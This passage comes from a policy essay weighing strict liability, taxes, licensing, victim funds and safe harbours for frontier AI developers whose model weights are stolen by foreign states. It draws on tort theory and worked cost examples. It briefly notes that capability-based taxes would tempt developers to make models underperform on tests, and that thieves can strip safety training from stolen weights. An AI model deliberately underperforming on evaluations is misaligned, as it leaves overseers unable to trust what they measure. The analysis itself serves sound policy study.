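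A charge that is too high is easier to correct than one that is too low. A legislature can lower it and developers can train the delayed models later, but nobody can get a stolen model back. In the meantime, though, patients would wait longer for better diagnoses and some training would move abroad. An excessive charge could also be hard to recognise, because if developers trained few models and no state stole one, it would be unclear whether the charge had prevented a disaster.

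## Whether it is fair to charge the victim of the theft

A developer could agree with every figure behind the charge and still object to paying it. In the power grid case, a foreign intelligence service stole the company's most valuable property, although the company had taken every precaution a court could reasonably require. The company's own government, with far greater powers, had not stopped the theft either. Under strict liability, an American court would still order the company to pay for the damage the thief caused.

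If a thief breaks into a locked car and runs someone over, few people would think the car's owner should pay the hospital bill. Strict liability could even help the attacker. A hostile government could steal a leading American company's model, use it to do $20 billion of damage to other people, and leave enough evidence for those harmed to sue the company into bankruptcy.

The charge's deterrent effect does not answer this objection. Fining burglars' parents might deter burglary, but it would be unfair to parents who had done nothing wrong. A fair charge requires a reason why the developer in particular should pay.

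### The other victims

The people injured with the developer's stolen model are victims too. If the court dismisses the suit over the power cut, the foreign government still pays nothing, and the injured bear the loss. Unless taxpayers cover it, the loss will fall on either the developer or the injured, though neither intended it.

The developer decided whether to train the model, where to store it and how long to keep it. It made those decisions knowing that foreign states wanted the model and expecting to profit from it. A patient on a ventilator made no decision that affected the risk and had probably never heard of the model.

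In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Adam Slavny argues that considerations like these should carry the most weight. He thinks liability should depend on how far each party could have avoided the risk and on who benefits from the risky activity. Avoidability clearly favours the patient over the developer. Benefit also favours the patient, though less clearly, because the hospital may use AI to treat its patients.

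The comparison is less favourable to some other victims. A grid operator that left a known software flaw unfixed for a year could have avoided much of the harm, and a bank that uses the developer's models every day shares in their benefits. Courts can reduce damages when victims were careless.

Economists have studied a similar problem in terrorism, where courts usually cannot reach the attackers. Lakdawalla and Talley (2006), in *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, modelled attacks on buildings that also injure passers-by. They found that the most efficient liability system would often bar passers-by from collecting damages from the building's owner, and might even let the owner collect from them. This is because crowds make a building a more attractive target, and people who expect compensation have less reason to stay away. Lakdawalla and Talley concluded that courts could hardly run such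 a system, and preferred a public insurance pool for potential targets, with direct compensation for the injured.

Hospital patients do nothing to attract thieves to a developer's network, so that reason for denying them damages does not apply. But Lakdawalla and Talley also show that what a target should pay can differ from what a victim should receive. A legislature that thought the full charge unfair to developers could make them pay part of the patients' losses and cover the rest with public money.

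### Risks that run one way

The best-known argument for making a blameless person pay comes from the legal scholar George Fletcher. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argues that courts should decide accident cases by looking only at the two parties and the risks each imposed on the other, not by working out which rule would do society the most good.

In Fletcher's view, people deserve compensation for harm from a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from any risk they imposed in return. Two aircraft flying near each other create the same danger for each other, so after a collision a pilot should pay only if he was negligent. But a family in a house under the flight path creates no danger for the pilot, so if he crashes into the house, he should pay even if he was not negligent. Fletcher bases this on each person's right to as much security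 as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

Having to pay for damage does not imply that the activity was wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, when sailing would have been foolhardy. The Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that he had acted reasonably, but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for damage to the dock, because the captain had protected the ship at the dock owner's expense.

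The risk between a frontier developer and a hospital patient is also one-sided. The risk would be closer to reciprocal if the attacker used the stolen model against another frontier developer, because that company also keeps weights that a state could steal and use against others. Under Fletcher's principle, neither company should owe the other anything in that case unless it was negligent. The same reasoning explains why the owner of the stolen car does not pay, since most adults own cars and expose one another to the same small risk that a thief will take one.

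A deliberate crime by someone else is harder to fit into this scheme. Fletcher discusses *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a new reservoir broke into an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, even though he had not been careless and the contractors who built it had. But a foreign intelligence service differs from those contractors because the developer did not hire it and it means to do harm.

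Fletcher treats a deliberate assault as an extreme kind of non-reciprocal risk, so the patient's strongest claim is against the foreign state. The patient also has a claim against the developer only if keeping the model had put the patient in unusual danger before the thief acted.

Whether it is fair to hold a developer liable after its model is stolen depends on how predictable the theft was. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.*, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The Supreme Court of Utah rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have been expected to anticipate the animals' reaction. A developer could make a similar argument if states rarely tried to steal AI models. But if the most capable states want frontier models and can probably get them, theft is a predictable result of having one. The developer's best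 defence, that nobody could have kept the state out, is weaker if the company knew this when it trained the model, because it then had good reason to expect the theft.

Fletcher also allows excuses, such as compulsion, even under strict liability. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, and the court excused him although he had endangered people on the street. A developer overpowered by a foreign state might ask for the same treatment, since its position at the moment of the break-in is much like the driver's. But the driver had no reason to expect a gunman when he started work, while the developer could foresee the theft when it decided to train. Fletcher says these excuses seldom arise in cases about blasting or crop dusting, because people choose to do such work and know its dangers.

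His other excuse, unavoidable ignorance, would help some developers. A company might have trained a model before anyone understood how exposed its weights were, or tested it thoroughly without finding the ability that the attacker later used. Since RAND published its findings in 2024, a frontier developer can hardly claim ignorance of state attackers, but it could still be honestly mistaken about what its model could do.

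### Bearing the costs of a profitable activity

Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* that those who benefit from an activity should bear the cost of the accidental injuries characteristic of it, even if they were not at fault. He considers it unfair to leave that cost with the injured person or to spread it over unrelated activities. The idea first entered the law around 1900 through workers' compensation, which treats injuries at work as a cost of production.

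On this view, a frontier developer that keeps the income from its models while patients bear the harm is not paying one of the costs of its business. The developer can also spread the cost of the harm among its investors and customers, while each patient bears an injury alone.

The words "accidental" and "characteristic" in Keating's principle make it hard to apply to theft. An attack on a power grid is not accidental, and it may not be characteristic of developing AI. Keating (2023) states the principle more broadly in *Enterprise Liability*, saying that activities should absorb both the harms and the wrongs they predictably produce. That wording could cover deliberate acts.

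Courts make employers pay for some wrongs they neither wanted nor could easily have prevented. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship at night and opened the valves of the dry dock that held it, damaging the dock. A federal appeals court made the government pay because sailors returning drunk from shore leave are a predictable part of running a ship. It added that the government would have owed nothing if he had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking. People near a bar face drunken customers whether or not the Coast Guard has a ship in port.

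Theft by an employee recruited by a foreign service would fit this reasoning fairly well, because the developer has to give some staff access to the weights and foreign services predictably try to recruit such people. A break-in from outside fits less well. The attack on the grid fits least, because the people who carry it out have no part in the developer's business.

The Coast Guard case also suggests that a developer should pay only if its activity exposed the victims to a danger they did not already face. If the state could have caused the same power cut on the same day with a model it had downloaded for free, the developer added nothing to the danger, so the economic case for charging it would fail too.

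Keating's principle also does not put the whole cost on the developer. If a model brings the public large benefits that the developer is not paid for, the public is one of the beneficiaries and should bear part of the cost. Like the economic argument, this supports subtracting unpaid benefits from the charge. The argument about dividing the cost also weakens once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, because the victims then bear the rest.

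### Responsibility for outcomes

Another reply comes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thinks people are responsible for how their actions turn out as well as for what they intended. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) gives the example of a driver who accidentally runs someone over. If the person dies, the driver has killed someone, even if he was not to blame.

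Honoré compares acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their plans succeed, even if they were partly lucky, so they cannot disown the results when they are unlucky. He calls this taking the rough with the smooth, meaning that whoever controls a situation that may turn out well or badly keeps the gains and must also accept the risk of loss. For example, a developer whose model earned $12 billion because a rival happened to make a mistake would keep the money.

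Honoré's account helps the patient less when a third party acts deliberately. He says that later interventions limit which consequences can be attributed to a person's action, and that people often stop tracing causes when they reach a voluntary act. In his example of a mugging, the person who hands over money is responsible for doing so, though he had no real choice. Few people would also hold him responsible for what the mugger then bought with it. By this reasoning, the developer is responsible for losing the model, but the foreign government is responsible for the attack, because it decided first to steal the model and then to shut down the grid.

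The patient could rely instead on another kind of responsibility that Honoré describes, which people accept when they take charge of something. Someone who promises to get a friend's children to school is responsible for whether they arrive. A developer that chooses to keep a dangerous model has similarly taken charge of it, and a large part of that task is protecting the model from thieves. On this view, the theft is a failure at that task, so it cannot end the developer's responsibility for the model.

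For Honoré, though, responsibility does not always bring legal liability. Someone who accidentally trips a stranger should apologise, help him up and get him treated if he is hurt, but may owe him nothing more. After a theft, the developer could at least warn the people the stolen model endangers and help them find the flaws it could exploit. Even someone who thinks damages are unfair could accept this duty. A developer that hides a theft to avoid lawsuits fails to meet it.

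Fletcher's and Keating's arguments therefore give the patient a reasonable claim to damages when the theft was predictable and the model added to the danger. Honoré's argument more clearly supports a duty to warn and help.

### A price or a punishment

The charge seems unfair partly because it suggests that a company ordered to pay must have done something wrong. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal economist Robert Cooter, separates having to pay from having done wrong. According to a 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation*, a price is money people pay for doing something the law permits, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something it forbids.

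Cooter distinguishes a price, which usually rises with the harm regardless of the person's state of mind, from a sanction, which usually depends on state of mind and need not rise with the harm. Strict liability is typically a price, since the developer pays for the damage whatever its managers knew or intended. Negligence is typically a sanction, since a developer that falls just short of the standard of care may have to pay for all the damage.

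Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm in particular cases, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know the right level of an activity. Nobody knows how many frontier models companies should train. After a power cut involving a stolen model, a court can at least add up the deaths, injuries and repairs, though it may struggle to work out how much of the damage would have happened without the model. Cooter's reasoning therefore gives some support to a price.

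Strict liability is also less insulting to the developer than negligence, although it costs a careful developer more. Under negligence, the injured have to persuade a jury that the robbed company deserves blame. After terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993, victims sued the buildings' owner, the Port Authority, for negligent security. Lakdawalla and Talley report that a jury found the Port Authority principally liable in 2005. New York's highest court dismissed the case in 2011, holding that the authority, as a public body, was immune from suits over such decisions. Strict liability would not have required the jury to compare the owner's fault with the bombers'.

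Some scholars think the law should sometimes hold carelessness against the victim of a crime. Benshahar and Harel (1995), in *Blaming the Victim*, point out that people guarding against crime for their own reasons usually take more or less care than is best for society. They suggest reducing the offender's punishment when the victim took too few precautions. Potential victims would then take more care to avoid losing some of the protection that the threat of punishment gives them. Harel (1993), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law*, argues that ignoring the victim's conduct is unfair as well as inefficient.

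Their proposal would do little about the theft of a model, because a foreign intelligence service does not expect an American court to punish it. It also concerns careless victims, whereas a strictly liable developer may have been careful. But it suggests that a person can be the victim of a crime and still answer for poor precautions. That is easier to justify when the poor precautions endangered other people, as a developer's would, than when they endangered only the owner's property.

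Damages are still an odd kind of price. The $500 in *Vincent* could repair a dock, but no payment can compensate a patient who has died. Calling the award a price also suggests that the company bought permission to put the patient at risk, when the patient never agreed to sell it. Some tort theorists avoid this by arguing that a company may lawfully run the risk but wrongs the people it injures if it refuses to compensate them. The award is then the company's debt to those people, and the company can pay it without admitting that training the model was wrong.

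Damages, unlike prices, also depend on luck. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of losing a model, and a theft does $20 billion of harm. On average, one of them pays $20 billion and four pay nothing, although all five took the same risk.

The company that pays may not have been the most careless. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 US government study that found that a "good" driver in Washington made at least nine errors of different kinds in five minutes. Most of those errors hurt nobody. Staff at every AI company also make mistakes, and a foreign intelligence service may happen to exploit mistakes at only one of them.

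Insurance could replace this gamble with a steady payment. At a fair price, each of the five developers would pay $4 billion, and the robbed company would be no worse off than the others. Without insurance, a careful developer that is robbed could reasonably complain that it alone is paying for a danger all five created. This complaint is likely to be common because insurers are reluctant to cover attacks by states. A charge collected from every developer in advance would be fairer in this respect, and it would also prevent a hostile government from choosing which company to bankrupt.

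Punitive damages are much harder to present as a price. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, says that courts use speech and punishment to express anger and indignation. The economic reasons for charging a developer punitive damages are that some thefts go unproven and that the developer risked a larger disaster, and neither reason involves anger. A court would still describe the extra charge as punishment, even for a developer with sound security. A legislature that wanted the higher charge could authorise it under another name and keep punitive damages for developers that hid a theft or ignored signs of a break-in.

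### Whether defence is the government's job

The developer can also argue that defending the country against foreign governments is the job of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which companies already pay taxes to support. Nobody expects a steel company to buy anti-aircraft guns. On this view, if a foreign service steals a model, those agencies have failed at least as badly as the developer.

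People routinely pay to protect themselves from ordinary crime. Shavell (1991) notes in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* that private spending on security against crime exceeds public spending. But those precautions are meant to stop ordinary criminals, and a top-tier state attacker has resources that no company can match.

American nuclear regulation contains a rule based on this distinction. Under the NRC's 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a company applying to build or run a reactor does not have to include design features specifically to protect it from attack or sabotage by an enemy, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The NRC's newer licensing rules repeat the exemption in section 53.110, *Attacks and destructive acts*, which was in force in May 2026.

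The rule goes back to a dispute over two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, feared that Cuba might bomb them during the four decades they were expected to run. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, let him take part in the hearing but not ask questions about enemy attack. It adopted the exemption as a formal rule in 1967. Siegel challenged both decisions without a lawyer and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

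The Commission justified its policy by arguing that a private company could not predict what form an enemy attack would take over the life of a plant, or design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon. It said that Americans had always relied on the military for this kind of defence, so all citizens shared the burden. It also said that much of the relevant information was secret and that discussing the rest at public hearings would be unwise. Other important industrial sites faced the same danger, which the Commission described as a risk "shared by the nation as a whole".

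The D.C. Circuit accepted that making applicants prove their reactors safe from enemy attack would stifle the civilian use of nuclear power. But it decided only that the Commission had the authority to make the rule, because Congress had given the agency unusually broad powers and the court found nothing in the law that required it to consider enemy attacks. *Siegel* therefore shows that a regulator may excuse companies from defending themselves against foreign enemies, but not that fairness requires it to.

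The exemption is also limited, since reactor owners still need guards, barriers and other defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) explains that the NRC bases its requirements for security against sabotage on how vulnerable plants are and what an attack could do. In *Siegel*, the court said applicants had to show that their plants were secure against the applicants' own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". A similar rule for AI would still require a developer to vet its staff and maintain ordinary security.

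The court also distinguished enemy attacks on reactors from the loss of nuclear material, saying that one of Congress's concerns was to keep privately held material "secure against loss or diversion". Stolen weights resemble stolen uranium more than a bombed reactor, because an enemy who steals either one can choose its victims later, while a bombed reactor releases its radiation where it stands. Under the part of nuclear law closest to model theft, the owner is therefore expected to keep dangerous material out of other people's hands.

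A company with no duty to defend itself against an attack may still have to compensate the people harmed by it. The nuclear exemption covers only design. Congress dealt with compensation separately in the Price-Anderson Act, which excludes acts of war but not sabotage in general. If a foreign agent sabotaged a reactor in peacetime, its owner could cite the exemption to explain why the plant had no special defences, but the industry's insurance might still have to compensate the neighbours.

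The Commission's practical reasons also apply much less to requiring compensation. No company could design a reactor to survive every weapon, which is a good reason not to require one to try, but it does not justify leaving the neighbours uncompensated. Strict liability is meant for dangers that remain after reasonable precautions. Secrecy complicates any lawsuit about espionage, but less so under strict liability, because the court does not have to decide how good the developer's defences should have been.

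If a foreign attack is a risk the whole country shares, it seems wrong to put the entire cost on one company. It is at least as wrong to put it on the patients who were in hospital when the power failed. Applying the idea of shared risk consistently would mean paying compensation from public funds.

How much the public should contribute depends partly on why the danger exists. Stealing a frontier model might give a foreign government a new weapon, whereas attacking a steelworks or a bridge would not. The developer chose to create the model for profit, and if taxpayers covered all the harm done with stolen models, they would be subsidising that choice.

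The developer has a much stronger claim on public money if the government shared in the decision. For example, the government might have asked the company to keep a dangerous model for military use when the company had planned to delete it, or refused to vet the company's staff and then told it to carry on training. The developer would then have had less choice about the risk, and the public would have received more of the benefit. Under both Fletcher's and Keating's principles, the government should then bear much of the cost.

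## Taxes, licences and government protection as alternatives

If liability for theft by states works mainly as a tax on frontier models, a legislature could tax those models directly, without involving the courts. It could also help protect the models, pay victims from a common fund, or forbid companies to hold the models.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with rules set in advance on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each approach costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment usually need direct constraints.

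### Shavell's four points applied to stolen models

A developer knows best what its model can do, what it is worth and how well the company guards it, but the government knows more about which foreign intelligence services want the model and what they could do with it. Liability leaves the decision to the developer, which has to guess about the attacker because much of the government's information is secret.

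The approaches also require the government to know different things. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm after an attack. To set a tax, the government has to estimate the harm and its probability beforehand. To decide whether a company may hold a model, it also has to judge what the model is worth.

The second point counts against liability. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, but if the risk is 1% a year, it could probably pay a tax of $2 billion a year.

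Victims may be unable to trace an attack to a stolen model, which would make it hard to hold the developer liable. A tax or a licence applies whether or not anyone discovers a theft.

Liability has only a small advantage in running costs for frontier AI. It is usually cheaper to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect everybody. But a regulator would have only a few frontier developers to inspect, and a single trial over a state's theft could last for years and depend on classified evidence.

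### A tax on holding dangerous models

A government could tax a developer for each year it keeps a model above some level of capability. Taxing possession makes more sense than taxing training alone, because each year gives a state another chance to steal the model. If one break-in exposes everything on a network, the tax should depend on the most dangerous model there, not on the number of models. The developer could then cut its bill by deleting that model or moving it to an offline vault.

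Such a tax gives a developer no reason to keep poor records, since hiding a theft would not lower the bill. It also avoids the danger Ramakrishnan describes of a company "gambling for resurrection". A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A developer might race to train an even more dangerous model in the years between an attack and a verdict.

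Weil nevertheless prefers tort law to a tax. In his AXRP interview, he says he used to advocate carbon taxes and still generally likes such taxes. It is hard to sue over climate change because everyone contributed to it, but carbon dioxide is easy to tax because each tonne does the same damage. He thinks the reverse is true of AI, because a particular system harms particular people, who know whom to sue, but there is no uniform unit of harm to tax. A tax based on a model's size would charge a developer that did extensive safety work the same as one that did none. Weil adds that if the government could measure each model's risk in advance, it could simply decide which models to allow, though a tax might still help when it was unsure of their benefits.

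His first reason is weaker for theft, because people harmed by a stolen model often won't know whose model it was. His objection that a tax ignores precautions also matters less while no available precaution can keep out a top-tier state attacker. The safety work he most wants to reward makes a model behave well, and a thief who has the weights can undo much of it.

The lack of a suitable unit to tax is a more serious problem. Computing power is easy to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in their ability to attack a power grid. The government could tax measured abilities instead, but developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

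*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) models injurers who differ in how dangerous they are, but whom the government cannot tell apart. With a tax alone, the best the government can do is charge everyone for the average harm. Safer injurers then do too little of the activity, and more dangerous ones do too much. Liability charges each injurer for its own harm, but only in the cases that victims bring to court.

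Suppose developer A could train a model worth $3 billion that would add $1 billion of expected harm, and developer B could train one worth $5 billion that would add $7 billion. Only A should train. The table compares a tax set at the average harm, liability when victims can prove half of all thefts, and both together. It leaves out the cost of security.

| Instrument | A's expected payment ($ billion) | B's expected payment ($ billion) | Who trains | Net social value ($ billion) |
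|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $4 billion | 4.0 | 4.0 | B only | −2 |
| Liability | 0.5 | 3.5 | Both | 0 |
| Liability and a tax of $2 billion | 2.5 | 5.5 | A only | 2 |

The tax alone stops model A when it should stop model B. Liability alone stops neither, because B's developer expects to pay for only half the harm. Together they stop only B, since liability makes B's developer pay more than A's and the tax makes up for the thefts that nobody proves.

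Shavell reaches the same conclusion more generally. Injurers should pay in full whenever they lose a suit, and a tax should cover only the shortfall. In a second version of his model, injurers are identical but can take precautions that the tax does not reflect, so a tax alone gives them no reason to take those precautions. The best tax alongside liability then equals the expected harm that escapes suit. For an AI model with $4.2 billion of expected harm, that would be $2.1 billion if victims could prove half of all thefts. Courts could raise damages instead, but a tax is not subject to the constitutional limit on punitive damages.

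He conjectures that taxes suit pollution of the air or large bodies of water, where harm is hard to trace and varies little between polluters, while liability suits oil spills and crane accidents. Stolen models are as hard to trace as pollution and vary in danger at least as much as oil tankers do, which is a good reason to use both taxes and liability.

### A licence to hold them

A licensing requirement would forbid a company to train or keep a model above a certain capability until an independent assessor confirmed that the company's security met a set level. Unlike a tax or damages, the requirement would restrain even a company with little or no money.

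In the five-model example, none of the models would be worth training if each theft caused $60 billion of harm. But a strictly liable developer would still train all five without security if victims could collect only $5 billion from it, leaving society $61 billion worse off. A licensing authority could prevent the whole loss by refusing permission.

The effect of a licence depends almost entirely on the security level it requires. Requiring SL3 would hardly slow the leading developers, which are already at or just below that level. Requiring SL4 might delay them for two or three years without stopping a top-tier state attacker. Requiring SL5 would in effect ban frontier models until about 2029 at the earliest, and perhaps until well after 2031. If a theft caused $20 billion of harm, a ban would forfeit the $11.8 billion of net value that three models provide under strict liability. A licence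 is therefore best suited to models whose theft could do far more damage than their developer could pay for.

If the ban and the licence covered only new models, developers would keep their existing ones on exposed networks while they waited for permission to train better ones.

In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests a less rigid licence. The regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much liability insurance, and the developer could go ahead if it could find and afford the cover. The regulator would not have to decide whether the system was worth having. However, insurers are unlikely to offer enough cover for theft by states, so the requirement could become an unintended ban.

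Licensing also concentrates power in one agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that an industry may find a central regulator easier to influence than courts spread over many states, and that regulators can fall behind a fast-moving technology. But a licence requirement applies to companies whatever they believe about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that under liability alone, the companies that develop models most eagerly may be those that most underestimate it.

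Ramakrishnan has moved towards supporting regulation as models have improved. In 2024 he wrote that detailed rules for AI might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought that these abilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials needed legal power to make sure developers investigated and reduced the risks.

### What governments and developers do now

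The United States has moved some way towards licensing without passing a licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

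Controlling a model's release does little to prevent theft. A state can steal a model while officials are still testing it, and withdrawing a model from customers does not in itself remove the weights from the company's servers. Delaying release may even make a theft more harmful, because the thief gets the model before defenders can use it. But the export-control episode shows that the government can act against a particular model within weeks, much faster than a lawsuit.

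Developers have also set their own security rules, but the 2025 versions did not promise a pause until the developer could keep out the strongest states. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required tighter security for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but that standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closest to a pause, saying the company would halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended security levels modelled on RAND's, up to about SL4, and said the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

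Each company can rewrite its framework at any time. Google DeepMind's condition also shows why voluntary pauses are hard to sustain when rivals carry on.

### Public protection and deterrence

Governments can supply counterintelligence that no company can buy, and they can also threaten states that steal AI. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority in AI security.

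Deterrence works only if the thief expects to lose more than it gains. If a stolen model is worth $10 billion to a foreign government, and the United States would identify the thief half the time, the penalty has to cost that government more than $20 billion. Sanctions on that scale would hurt the United States too, so the threat might not be believable. It is also awkward for the United States to enforce a rule against stealing secrets when its own agencies steal them.

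It may be easier to deter a state from using a stolen model than from stealing it. A nine-day power cut is more visible than the copying of a file, and governments already threaten retaliation for attacks on critical infrastructure. A state that kept the model for research, or for a war in which it no longer feared retaliation, would be harder to deter.

Government protection would be very valuable if it worked. Suppose a public programme cut the chance that a state steals each of the five models from 20% to 5%, while the developer bought standard security to keep criminals out. Each model would then cost society $1.4 billion, so the developer should train four of them, for a net social value of $22.4 billion before the cost of the programme. The best result without the programme is $11.8 billion, so society should be willing to pay up to $10.6 billion for it.

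Free protection would encourage too much training, though only slightly in this example. A developer that paid for neither the programme nor the remaining harm would train all five models, and net social value before subtracting the programme's cost would be $22 billion.

How developers pay matters more. If the programme cost $8 billion and the government divided that equally among four models, the developer would owe $2 billion for each model on top of the $1.4 billion for security and remaining harm. Facing a total of $3.4 billion, the developer would give up the $3 billion model, even though training it would add nothing to the programme's cost. A levy on profits would avoid this. Any charge on each model should cover only the harm and the extra protection costs that the model adds.

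Public protection could also make the government dependent on the companies it guards. An agency that had spent billions protecting a model might be slow to tell its owner to delete it.

### A fund for victims

A public fund could pay the injured patients and the factories in the power grid case without making them sue. If the fund required victims to prove that the attackers used a stolen American model, many would fail for the same reasons as in court. A fund for anyone hurt by a state's cyberattack on critical infrastructure would pay more people more quickly, but developers could reasonably object to compensating victims of attacks that involved no stolen model.

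The source of the money determines whether the fund slows training. General taxation would not affect developers. Equal payments from each company would affect only whether it stayed in the industry. Contributions could instead rise with the danger of the models a company held. These would act like the tax on possession, and danger would be just as hard to measure, but the money would go to victims instead of the treasury.

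Contributions to the fund would also build up too slowly to cover an early disaster. If developers together paid in $10 billion a year, the fund would need 20 years to cover a $200 billion catastrophe, ignoring interest. Taxpayers would have to guarantee any shortfall before then.

If the fund replaced lawsuits entirely, developers would lose part of their incentive to keep criminals out. Congress could preserve that incentive by letting the fund recover its payments from a developer that had neglected standard security.

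### Combining a standard with a limited charge

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models injurers who must meet a minimum standard of care and are also liable for harm. A regulator that cannot tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all. If regulation is the only control, that standard will be too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability leads some of the dangerous ones to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower and spare the safer ones unnecessary expense. Liability adds nothing when companies have so little money, or face so little chance of a suit, that none of them goes beyond the standard.

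This fits theft by criminals well, because a company can help prevent it. But Shavell's model deals only with care, and for theft by states the charge is useful mainly for its effect on activity.

A legislature could serve both purposes with a mixed rule. A developer that neglected an effective precaution, such as standard security, would pay full damages. One that took the precaution and lost a model anyway would pay a limited amount. A careless developer could no longer avoid all payment by arguing that a state would have broken in regardless, because it would still owe the limited amount.

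The table applies different limits to the five-model example, in which each theft does $20 billion of harm. The developer buys standard security in every case.

| Most that a careful developer owes per theft | Expected charge per model ($ billion) | Models trained | Net social value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 7.0 |
| $10 billion | 2.1 | 4 | 10.4 |
| $14 billion | 2.9 | 3 | 11.8 |
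| $20 billion | 4.2 | 3 | 11.8 |

A limit of $14 billion works as well as full liability here, because it is just enough to make the $3 billion model unprofitable. It would also be easier to pay and insure. But no legislature would know the right limit exactly, and any limit treats a model that could do $200 billion of damage like one that could do $20 billion.

A tax could cover the expected harm that liability leaves out. If a $200 billion catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm would be $2 billion. With liability limited to $10 billion, the developer's expected damages would be only $0.1 billion, and a tax of $1.9 billion would cover the rest. Shavell applies this principle to unproven harms, and the example extends it to large ones.

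### What a safe harbour does

The first row of the table is a full safe harbour, in which a developer that meets the security standard owes nothing. The developer still has an incentive to buy standard security, but liability no longer discourages it from training more models, so it trains all five, as it does under negligence.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that a company that is immune once it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it, so safety practice may stop improving while people are still learning what works. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, not as complete protection from liability.

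*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes the best economic case for safe harbours. It assumes that courts make mistakes and that an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company. Fear of mistaken verdicts then discourages useful activity, and a regulator can encourage that activity by deciding in advance which companies need extra precautions. Companies that comply should be fully immune if even the activity of negligent companies does more good than harm. Otherwise, they should pay reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full immunity might suit some very valuable drugs, but not cars or aeroplanes.

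Frontier models may well bring large benefits that their developers are not paid for, and juries could easily make mistakes about computer security. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer also assume that the activity is always worthwhile when companies take proper precautions, so stopping a company from operating is never best. The case for a brake on frontier AI rests instead on the possibility that some models do society more harm than good even with good security, as two do in the five-model example. A legislature that thought all well-protected models worth having would have no reason to want the brake, and could offer the safe harbour.

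A safe harbour does much less damage if its standard is very demanding. If developers had to use the improved version of top security to qualify, full immunity would again have the same effect as a negligence rule, and society would be only $0.2 billion worse off than under strict liability. Until that security existed, no developer could qualify, so all of them would still face the full charge.

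Promising immunity would also strengthen the developer's incentive to make the discovery. The developer would gain $8.2 billion from it with a safe harbour, compared with $3.6 billion under strict liability. Society would gain only $3.4 billion from the discovery's use in this developer's models, but rivals could use it too, so the larger reward might be closer to the discovery's full value.

Immunity for meeting SL3 would have the opposite effect, because the leading companies could qualify almost immediately and would then pay nothing for the thefts that SL3 cannot prevent.

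A legislature can also create a safe harbour by accident. Weil warns in the AXRP interview that judges sometimes read a new regulatory law as replacing tort claims on the same subject. A licensing law could avoid this with a savings clause, which states that those claims remain in place.

Any reduction in damages could depend on the developer's honesty as well as its security. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused, and personal liability for directors if the company had not employed independent investigators before a catastrophe. Under the mixed rule, a developer that hid a theft or kept no useful logs could lose the limit on its damages. This would give developers a reason to look for thieves, which strict liability alone does not.
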